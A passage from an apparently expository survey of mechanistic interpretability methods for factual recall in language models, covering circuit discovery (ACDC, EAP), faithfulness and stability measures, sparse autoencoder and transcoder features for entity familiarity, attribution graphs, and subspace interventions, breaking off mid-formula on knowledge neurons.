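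Researchers draw the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that reads its output. (Attribution graphs apply the same idea to features, which are smaller units.) *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The number of complete paths from input to output grows exponentially with the number of layers, so most studies test single edges.

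### Automated search

ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, tests the edges one by one, starting from the output and working backwards. It replaces the activation on an edge and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge, and all later tests run without it.

When a model has redundant paths, the order in which a search tests them determines which one it keeps. If paths A and B can each supply "Paris" alone, a search that tests A first removes it, because deleting it changes nothing, and then keeps B, which has become necessary. Testing B first would keep A instead. Either circuit may well produce "Paris", but it omits the backup path, so the full model might still answer "Paris" after an experimenter disables that circuit.

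ACDC is also slow, because every edge needs at least one more run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, approximate the effect of corrupting the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ by

$$L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{clean}} \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

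Here $L$ is the quantity of interest, such as the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome". The vectors $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how fast $L$ changes as the input to $v$ changes. Computing these values for every edge takes two ordinary runs of the model and one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. The experimenter then keeps the edges whose estimates have the largest absolute values.

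The formula assumes that $L$ keeps changing at the rate it has in the clean run. This fails for a saturated unit, whose output has levelled off. For example, a unit might have input $z = 6$ for the Eiffel Tower and $z = -6$ for the Colosseum, with a score difference between "Paris" and "Rome" of $10\,\sigma(z) - 5$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in a linear probe. The difference is 4.98 for the Eiffel Tower and −4.98 for the Colosseum, so swapping the input changes the answer and lowers the difference by 9.95. But the slope of the score difference at $z = 6$ is only 0.025, so EAP estimates the effect as −12 × 0.025 = −0.30, about 3 percent of the true value, and would probably leave the unit out.

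Hanna and colleagues reduce this error with integrated gradients, in a variant called EAP-IG. Instead of using the slope at the clean input, they average it over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean one. With five steps in the example, at −3.6, −1.2, 1.2, 3.6 and 6, the average slope is 0.82 and the estimate is −9.84. In a real model, they blend the initial vectors of the two prompts, written $x$ and $x'$, and run the model on each blend:

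$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

They use $m = 5$. The result is still an approximation, because blending the prompts changes every component at once, while patching changes one edge.

Gradients can also exaggerate an effect. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP's estimates and true patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and EAP overestimated the effects of the outlying edges. On two of three tasks, EAP still did better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain.

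However, agreement with a hand-made circuit is a doubtful way to judge these methods. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG both selected most of the components in such circuits, but EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful on many tasks, meaning they reproduced the full model's behaviour more closely. Circuits found by actual patching were sometimes more faithful than those from either method. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds that all these gradient methods need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which for facts usually means finding a second subject with the same number of tokens.

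### Circuits for kinds of knowledge

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used ACDC to search for circuits that recall facts. They studied GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and TinyLlama, and reported detailed scores for GPT-2 medium on 14 kinds of knowledge, including facts, common sense, word forms and social biases. They built each circuit from examples the model already answered correctly, and tested each edge by setting its activation to zero. Finding one circuit took one to two days.

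They then ran each circuit on its own and counted an answer as correct if the right token was among the top ten. The table gives the share of correct answers on the examples from the search and on held-out examples:

| Kind of knowledge | Edges in circuit | Full model, search examples | Circuit, search examples | Full model, held-out | Circuit, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
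| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Native language of a person | 92 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Capital of a country | 451 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colour of a fruit's inside | 433 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of all 14 | | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Yao and colleagues report that circuits containing less than 10 percent of the model's computation graph keep more than 70 percent of its performance on average. Random circuits of the same size scored zero. Results varied widely between circuits, and the one for fruit colours lost most of the model's ability.

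On held-out examples, five of the 14 circuits scored higher than the full model. Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components had been interfering with the knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the search procedure deletes an edge whenever removing it lowers the right answer's score by less than the threshold, so it also deletes every edge whose removal raises that score. A circuit selected this way can be expected to score higher than a faithful copy of the model. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect because keeping only helpful edges would improve a circuit's performance but discard important components that lower the right answer's score.

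The top-ten measure also makes some relations easy. A circuit that ignored the country and promoted ten common languages would get many answers right. One could test for this by changing the country in the prompt and checking whether the circuit's ranking changes too. The dataset is also small, with 24 country-language pairs. If half were held out, a rise from 0.16 to 0.75 would mean nine correct answers instead of two. Another table in the paper lists GPT-2 medium as ranking the right answer in the top ten for all 24 languages and all 24 capitals, which is hard to reconcile with held-out scores of 0.16 and zero.

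The circuits reveal more about how components work together. For "The official language of France is", one head in layer 14 attended to the words for the relation and produced tokens such as "language", while another attended to "France". The second head's output, decoded with the logit lens, already contained "French". This head therefore seems to extract the answer, as Geva, Bastings and colleagues describe, rather than pass on the country for a later MLP to convert. The MLP in layer 17 read from both heads, and "French" was the top-ranked token afterwards. When Yao and colleagues ablated a head that attends to the subject, the names of other languages, such as Italian and Spanish, became more likely, and ablating a relation head made words such as "a" and "that" more likely.

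### Several mechanisms, one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied this division of labour in the open model Pythia-2.8B. They used direct logit attribution, which splits a token's final score into contributions from individual components. This works because the final vector is a sum of component outputs and the unembedding is linear, apart from a rescaling step. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so they could also split each head's contribution into the parts that came from the subject and from the relation.

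They found four mechanisms at the last token of prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of":

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and extract facts about it, such as Italy or Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs promote many countries without favouring the right one.

These contributions add up. In this invented example, no mechanism ranks Italy first, but their sum does:

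| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive when several components contribute independently to the right answer, each favours a different set of tokens, and the sets overlap on that answer. Recall that just repeats the same computation in two heads does not meet this definition.

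Subject heads also extract facts other than the one requested. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of them promoted "basketball". This complicates the idea that attention picks out only the requested attribute, and it explains why wrong but related tokens rank high in the output. Chughtai and colleagues tested whether relation heads use the subject by patching the outputs of the leading ones. This did not lower performance on average.

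The dataset was small and handwritten. Brief checks found similar mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, although relation heads seemed to depend more on the subject in larger models. Direct logit attribution also misses indirect effects. A component that writes nothing resembling "Italy" may still be essential because a subject head depends on its output.

Because recall is additive, a circuit search can miss components that contribute to the answer. If the experimenter measures the score of "Italy" minus the score of "Spain", the search drops any component that raises both scores equally, because it doesn't change the difference. The resulting circuit explains why the model prefers Italy to Spain but not why it names a country at all.

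### What a faithfulness score measures

To test a circuit's faithfulness, an experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces the activations on all edges outside the circuit. Hanna and colleagues take the replacements from a corrupted prompt and compute

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance and $b$ and $b'$ are the full model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose that the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then 7/8, or 87.5 percent. Kevin Wang and colleagues instead divided the circuit's score difference by the full model's, which here gives 3/4, or 75 percent, for the same output.

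The choice of replacement can matter much more. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87 percent. The original paper specified the circuit as a set of edges at certain token positions but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated the edges at those positions, the median score was well over 100 percent. Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Even under a single method, scores varied widely between prompts, so a circuit with a good average score could still behave unlike the model on many examples.

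Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B for recalling which sport an athlete plays. When they replaced activations with averages, ablating the entire model left accuracy near 33 percent, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they instead used activations from an athlete who played a different sport, both the fully ablated model and the circuit scored zero. These replacements pushed the answer towards the wrong sport, and the circuit was too weak to overcome this. Miller and colleagues note that the researchers who found the circuit wanted to locate the recall step, not to describe the whole computation, so the result doesn't refute them.

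A tiny model compiled from a known program shows why no single score is correct. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Setting that edge's value to zero breaks the model, but replacing it with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every prompt. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether finding the positions counts as part of the task.

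Relation heads that promote countries for every landmark give nearly the same output for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so swapping landmarks leaves these heads out of the circuit. Zero ablation, which Yao and colleagues used, can include them, but it can also include components that handle grammar, and it may push the model into states it never normally reaches.

### How much circuits vary

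In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how much a circuit changes when researchers repeat the search under slightly different conditions. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 14, their index is 14/26, or 0.54.

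They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, on verb agreement, and on completing a span of years with a later year. None of these tasks involves recalling a fact about a named subject. In one test, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts at random, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They also used newly generated prompts and paraphrases. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's:

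| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts of the same type | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Part of this variation comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its average. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

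Changing the settings had even larger effects. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one EAP-IG configuration produced a circuit of 10 edges and another produced a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared only three edges (a Jaccard index of 0.086), but their circuit errors were almost the same, 0.20 and 0.19, so quite different circuits can score about equally well on this measure.

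Other cases provide weaker evidence. On IOI in the same model, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so their low overlap is little evidence about whether a circuit that reproduced the behaviour would be stable. The Jaccard index also gives every edge equal weight, so overlap could be low even if the most important edges were stable. A model with redundant routes to an answer, like those Hochman and colleagues found for facts, could also have several valid circuits.

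Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat each search on at least 100 resampled datasets and report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend justifying the chosen settings, reporting how other settings change the result, and varying the corrupted prompts or the noise strength. These checks are at least as important for knowledge circuits as for the circuits in the study, because some relations have only a few dozen known facts that can be used to find a circuit.

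### From one relation to another

Circuits for different relations share some components. In GPT-2 medium, Yao and colleagues found the same head in circuits for the country of a city, the language of a country and the birthplace suggested by a name. Another head appeared in the circuits for official languages and official currencies. Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that mattered for both sports and countries.

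A head shared by the language and currency circuits doesn't show that the language circuit can recall currencies. The head may supply general information about a country, while the components that select the currency lie outside the language circuit. Yao and colleagues did not run one relation's circuit on another relation's prompts. Such a test would ablate everything outside the language circuit and compare its score on currency questions with the scores of the currency circuit and of random circuits of the same size. Until someone does this, the language circuit can suggest which components to test for currencies, but it supports claims only about languages, on prompts like those used in the search and with the same kind of ablation.

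For facts about superheroes that the model could recall in both directions, Yao and colleagues found that the circuits for the two directions shared about 70 percent of their components. Chughtai and colleagues, however, describe recall as a one-way process from subject to object. They argue that training on "A is B" strengthens only the route from A to B, which would help explain the reversal curse. The two findings are compatible because the model had already learned the superhero facts in both directions.

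Differences between circuits need the same caution as similarities. If the language and currency circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.5, and two searches on resampled language prompts agreed no better than that, the difference could come entirely from the search. It wouldn't show that the model uses different mechanisms for the two relations.

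## Features and subspaces as units of analysis

The circuits described so far consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. A single MLP layer helps recall many facts, so a circuit that contains it does not show which part of the layer helps recall facts about the Eiffel Tower. Neurons are smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might be active for French landmarks, basketball players and legal citations.

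### More concepts than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept a direction across several neurons instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose two neurons, whose values can be negative, have to represent three concepts. The network can place the concepts 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
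| Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Basketball | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Iron | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later component reads a concept by taking the dot product of the two values with that concept's row. If only Paris is present, the readings are 1 for Paris and −0.5 for the other two concepts, and a ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. If Paris and basketball are both present, their rows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of the two reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

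Storing concepts in overlapping sets of neurons works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data and found that the networks stored more concepts than they had neurons when each concept was rare. Facts fit this condition, since most texts mention neither the Eiffel Tower nor basketball.

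Silencing neuron 1 in the example would erase Paris and also distort the other two concepts. A single direction, rather than a single neuron, stands for Paris. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that searches for features without labels. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use a version that rewrites a residual-stream vector $x$ as

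$$\mathrm{SAE}(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + c, \qquad a_j(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(x \cdot e_j + b_j)$$

For each feature $j$ in the dictionary, the vector $e_j$ measures how strongly the feature is present. JumpReLU sets this strength to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The vector $d_j$ is the feature's direction, and $c$ and $b_j$ are constants. Training minimizes

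$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert a(x)\rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second counts the active features and multiplies the count by a penalty $\lambda$.

The choice of $\lambda$ affects which features the dictionary learns. Suppose one dictionary reconstructs a vector from 2 features with an error of 0.3, and another uses 40 features with an error of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the losses are 0.32 and 0.50, so training favours the first dictionary. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the losses are 0.302 and 0.14, so training favours the second.

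Researchers then must work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists several known failures of SAEs, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when training restarts from a different random seed. The training loss doesn't require features to match anything the model uses, and on some benchmarks partly random dictionaries score as well as trained ones.

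An SAE can list the features present after an MLP layer, but it doesn't show how the layer produced them. A transcoder imitates the layer instead. It receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert a(x)\rVert_1$$

TC has the same form as the SAE above. The penalty is the sum of the strengths, a common substitute for counting the active features. Because $e_j$ now reads from the layer's input and $d_j$ writes to its output, each feature resembles a neuron with a key and a value. A transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also write to the outputs of later MLPs.

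### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to test whether a model represents its own ability to recall facts about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are rough, since a model can guess an attribute correctly, or fail to recall the attributes tested but recall others.

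For every feature, they measured how often it was active at the last token of known names and of unknown names, and took the difference. They then scored each feature by its smallest difference across entity types and chose the features with the highest scores, so a feature had to separate known from unknown names for both players and songs. The best features came from the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature was active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

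To test the features' effect, the researchers steered the chat version of the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

The researchers steered the models with known-entity and unknown-entity features at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity feature made the smaller model refuse almost every time. Steering with the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

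The SAEs were trained on the base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training reused an existing mechanism for recognizing entities.

They also proposed that failing to recognize a name could block factual recall at the step where the model extracts attributes. Two attention heads that extract attributes in Gemma paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones, and steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered that attention even for well-known names.

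### Steering and natural use

Later work has found similar mechanisms in other models. Anthropic's researchers found features for known entities in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress the model's default refusal. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma-4-12B along a single familiarity direction in one layer. Steering raised the refusal rate from 24 to 100 percent on well-known Polish entities and lowered it from 73 percent to zero on unknown ones. The other eleven models in the study did not refuse even without steering, so the result comes from only one model.

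But a direction that detects unknown entities doesn't necessarily cause refusals. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes one that separates fake from real entities 6.9 times as widely as the average random direction. It directly lowers the output scores of refusal words such as "fictional" and raises the score of "The", a common start for a fabricated answer. These direct effects don't rule out the opposite effect through later layers.

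Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested Ferrando and colleagues' features in Gemma 2 2B more closely and confirmed that they distinguish known from unknown entities. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at a strength of 400 raised the share that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent.

Steering of this size adds a vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector. Che and Li therefore also set the unknown-entity feature to a high value that still occurs in normal use, near the 95th percentile, at only the last token of the name. This raised the share of unanswered questions by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Raising the feature at the same token to the value that steering reaches increased the share by 12 points. Steering increased it by 46 points, and the remaining difference may arise because steering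 also changes all later tokens of the prompt.

The known-entity feature did no better. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole vector from the run with the common name into the run with the rare name recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

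In a further experiment, Che and Li swapped values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. "Installation" copies a value from the unknown entity's run into the known entity's run, which tests sufficiency. "Removal" copies in the opposite direction, which tests necessity. For "rescue", they changed an earlier layer so that the model became less likely to decline, then restored the feature's value later in the network. The table gives the share of the natural difference in behaviour that each swap reproduced or removed, and the share of the earlier change that the rescue reversed:

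| What they swapped | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Gemma declined questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often than questions about known ones, so 0.12 corresponds to about 3 points. Neither SAE feature had a statistically significant effect. Che and Li calculated the known–unknown directions in the next two rows without an SAE, as the difference between the average vectors for unknown and known entities. In Llama, this direction was nearly sufficient but hardly necessary, as one would expect if other components can take over when it is missing. In Gemma,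 it was closer to necessary than to sufficient.

The grammar features, which help the model choose between "is" and "are", show that the tests can detect a strong effect. But comparing them with the entity features is uneven, because Che and Li swapped 147 grammar features at six places in the network but swapped each entity feature alone, at one token.

Steering alone shows only that the unknown-entity feature can control refusals. Ferrando and colleagues also tested removal, which doesn't involve a large change to the activations in one direction. They edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction at any layer or token, and refusals fell sharply. Che and Li found a similar contrast between local and global removal for a direction that controls refusals of instructions. Setting it to zero at one token in one layer lowered refusals by 5 points,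 while ablating it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-entity feature may therefore matter when it acts in many places at once, although removing a direction everywhere can also damage other features that overlap with it.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs to show how features combine to produce an answer. They first build a replacement model by substituting a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs. They then run one prompt through it and draw a graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely output tokens. Each edge gives one node's direct contribution to another. To make these contributions linear, they hold attention weights and normalization factors fixed at their values for that prompt.

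The transcoder never reproduces the MLPs' output exactly, so the graph also contains error nodes, which add the difference. Suppose an MLP adds 10 to the score of "Paris" and the transcoder's features account for 7. An error node adds the other 3. The replacement model then gives the same output as the original on this prompt, but the graph doesn't explain how the MLP produced those 3 points.

Even without errors, the graph would be a hypothesis about the original model, because the transcoder is a different network that may reach the same output by different steps. For example, the original might identify France in one layer and use it to find Paris in a later one. A cross-layer feature could read the landmark early and write "Paris" straight into the later layer, so the graph would omit the intermediate step. Because attention weights are held fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head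 attended to "Tower". Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a partial account of a model's steps. Researchers check them by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of unexplained error. The replacement score is the share of paths from prompt to answer, weighted by strength, that pass through features rather than error nodes. The completeness score also gives partial credit to paths that contain some error. Neither score measures whether the original model works as the graph describes.

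### Comparing graphs before and after an edit

A graph can contain far more features than a researcher can interpret by hand. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) try to find the features related to one fact by editing that fact and looking for features that change. They edit Gemma 2 2B with MEMIT, a method that changes MLP weights in several layers, and use a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features.

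For the Eiffel Tower, they edit the model to answer "Rome" and build one graph for the original model and one for the edited model, with the same prompt and transcoder. For each feature at each token, they compute

$$\delta = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{\max(a_{\text{after}},\, a_{\text{before}})}$$

where $a$ is the feature's activation. A value of 1 means that the feature appeared after the edit, and −1 means that it disappeared. They rank the features by the size of $\delta$ times the change in the feature's influence, which is the share of the answer's score that flows through it. The original graph's influence is on "Paris" and the edited graph's is on "Rome".

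Across 500 edits of facts from the CounterFact dataset, this definition of change was far too broad. Under it, 94.4 percent of the nodes in the edited graphs counted as gained, and 27.2 percent of those in the original graphs counted as lost. Friedman and Song therefore added a threshold based on prompts about facts they had not edited. A feature's change had to exceed that of 99 percent of the features on those prompts. Only 14.0 percent of nodes on the gained side and 3.2 percent on the lost side met this threshold.

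In the Eiffel Tower example, the highest-ranked feature that disappeared is active on texts such as "Grand Palais at Paris". Features that appeared respond to Roman emperors, Romulus and Remus, and the papacy, so the method found more than the names of the two cities. However, some features that appeared near the edited layers recurred in many unrelated edits and had no recognizable meaning. Friedman and Song think these reflect the editing itself. Many of the new features were at the last token of the landmark's name in layers 7 to 10, where MEMIT had changed the weights. Their positions show where the edit took effect, but not where the original model had stored the tower's location.

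Friedman and Song then patched the selected features into the unedited model on up to 24 edits. They activated features that had appeared, to raise the new answer, and suppressed features that had disappeared, to lower the old one. For comparison, they patched equally many features chosen only by their influence in a single graph, which requires no comparison of graphs. The table gives the change in the answer's score, relative to the average score of all tokens, when they patched the top 5 percent together:

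| Aim of the patch | Features passing the floor only | Circuit-Diff ranking | Influence ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | no | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | yes | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | no | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Circuit-Diff was better than the influence ranking at finding features that raise the new answer. For lowering the old answer, the influence ranking did about as well as Circuit-Diff without the floor and better with it. The influence ranking also did better in most settings when the researchers tested eight edits by patching one feature at a time.

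These patches multiplied a feature's activation by up to eight, and the researchers reported results for each set at the strength that worked best. The results therefore have the same limitation that Che and Li found in steering, since a feature amplified eightfold may have an effect that it doesn't have in ordinary recall.

The edit also made the graphs less reliable for the edited fact, which is the one the method is meant to study. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the completeness score by about 0.06. Neither changed much on prompts about other facts. Friedman and Song reused the old transcoder for the edited model so that the features would keep their meanings. Changes that it couldn't represent probably went into the error nodes. Briefly fine-tuning the transcoder on the edited model did not restore the score.

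### Learning a subspace from its effects

Researchers who use SAEs or transcoders extract features first and then work out what the features mean. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead starts from a hypothesis about the model's computation, for example that the vector at "Tower" holds the landmark's city separately from its building material.

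The method tests this with interchange interventions, which swap the value of one variable between two runs. If the hypothesis is right, giving the Eiffel Tower the Colosseum's value for the city should change the answer about the city to "Rome" but leave the answer about the material as "iron". Since the city may not have neurons of its own, DAS looks for a subspace, a small set of directions. It performs the swap as

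$$h' = h + R^\top (R\,h_s - R\,h)$$

Here $h$ is the vector from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_s$ is the one from the Colosseum run. The rows of $R$ are perpendicular to each other, have length one and span the subspace. The formula replaces the component of $h$ in that subspace with that of $h_s$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. Training adjusts $R$, with the model's weights fixed, to make the swaps produce the predicted answers. The experimenter then measures how often swaps produce the predicted answers on pairs that were not in the training data. RAVEL, a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses tests of this kind on facts about entities.

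DAS learns from the model's behaviour, whereas a probe learns from labels. A direction that later layers ignore can't change the output by itself. But training can select any subspace that produces the right answers, even one the model doesn't normally use.

### The dispute over dormant paths

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) showed how a subspace can pass this test without being the one the model uses. In a small example of this problem with three MLP neurons, later layers ignore neuron 1, and the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Rome" is twice neuron 2's value plus neuron 3's value.

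| Run | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | "Paris" minus "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Eiffel Tower after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Neuron 1 tracks the city but has no effect on the answer. Neuron 2 could affect the answer but is dormant, because it is zero for both landmarks. Only neuron 3 carries the city to the output. The swap in the last row uses the direction that gives neurons 1 and 2 equal weight, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two landmarks differ along this direction because of neuron 1, but the swap also changes neuron 2, which reverses the answer. Swapping neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone would not change the answer.

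Removing the direction from the Eiffel Tower run would not reveal the problem either. It would move neuron 2 to −0.5 and lower the score difference from 1 to 0, so the direction would also appear necessary. Using values observed on real prompts, as Che and Li do, is not enough, because swapping in the Colosseum's natural value along the direction still produces an unnatural combination of neuron values.

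Makelov and colleagues found such directions in a language model, both on the IOI task and in factual recall. To detect them, they split a direction into the part that the MLP's output matrix ignores and the part it passes on, then checked whether the second part worked alone. In the example, the second part is neuron 2, so the effect would disappear. They also showed that these swaps are closely related to small edits of the MLP's weights, which offers one reason an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact. They showed a case where a subspace method succeeded because they knew where to look from earlier circuit analysis, and they did not reject such methods in general.

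Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that some good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. For instance, two variables may share neurons, and a direction that changes only one of the variables may have to include a neuron that the next layer ignores. Removing that neuron from the direction could then make a correct explanation fail the check. They also argued that the illusions Makelov and colleagues observed in practice resulted from how that team had trained and tested its subspaces.

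The reply weakens the check as an automatic test, but a swap could still work through a dormant path. The risk also depends on where the swap is made. Che and Li point out that the original construction relies on MLP activations that the output matrix ignores, and Makelov and colleagues consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. In either place, an experimenter can check whether the state after a swap resembles any that real prompts produce. In the example, neuron 2 is never −1 on an ordinary prompt about the two landmarks.

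### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

DAS uses only rotations of the activation space, so it assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. If a model encodes the city non-linearly, DAS may miss it. A more general method could use any invertible function, called an alignment map, to translate activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. It would then swap a variable and use the inverse function to translate the result back.

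Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on the function that maps the network's representations to the algorithm's variables. In one experiment, they applied flexible maps to language models with random weights. The maps reached 100 percent accuracy on interchange interventions for indirect object identification (IOI), although the models couldn't do the task.

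This can happen because a flexible map can do the computation itself. If the activations differ for every input, the map can recover which input the model received, calculate the variable that the algorithm calls for, and choose an activation that leads to the desired output. A probe that can memorize its labels has the same problem. Restricting maps to linear ones makes a good match more informative, but only if the model encodes its variables linearly, and researchers have not agreed on how much flexibility to allow. Fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the model gives a baseline, because an untrained network holds no facts about landmarks and any success there must come from the map.

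## Editing weights as a test of where facts are stored

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer, whereas activation patching and feature swaps alter the model only for a single run. Engineers want to use it to correct outdated facts without retraining a model. Researchers have also used it to test where facts are stored. If changing the weights in one region makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they infer that the region had stored the tower's location.

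But the new weights might instead override a fact stored in other layers. If they can, the same kind of edit should work in many places, whereas if the fact is stored in one region, the edit should work less well elsewhere.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the individual MLP neurons that express a fact. They studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 MLP neurons per layer. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they gave neuron $i$ the score

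$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i) = \bar{w}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w}_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

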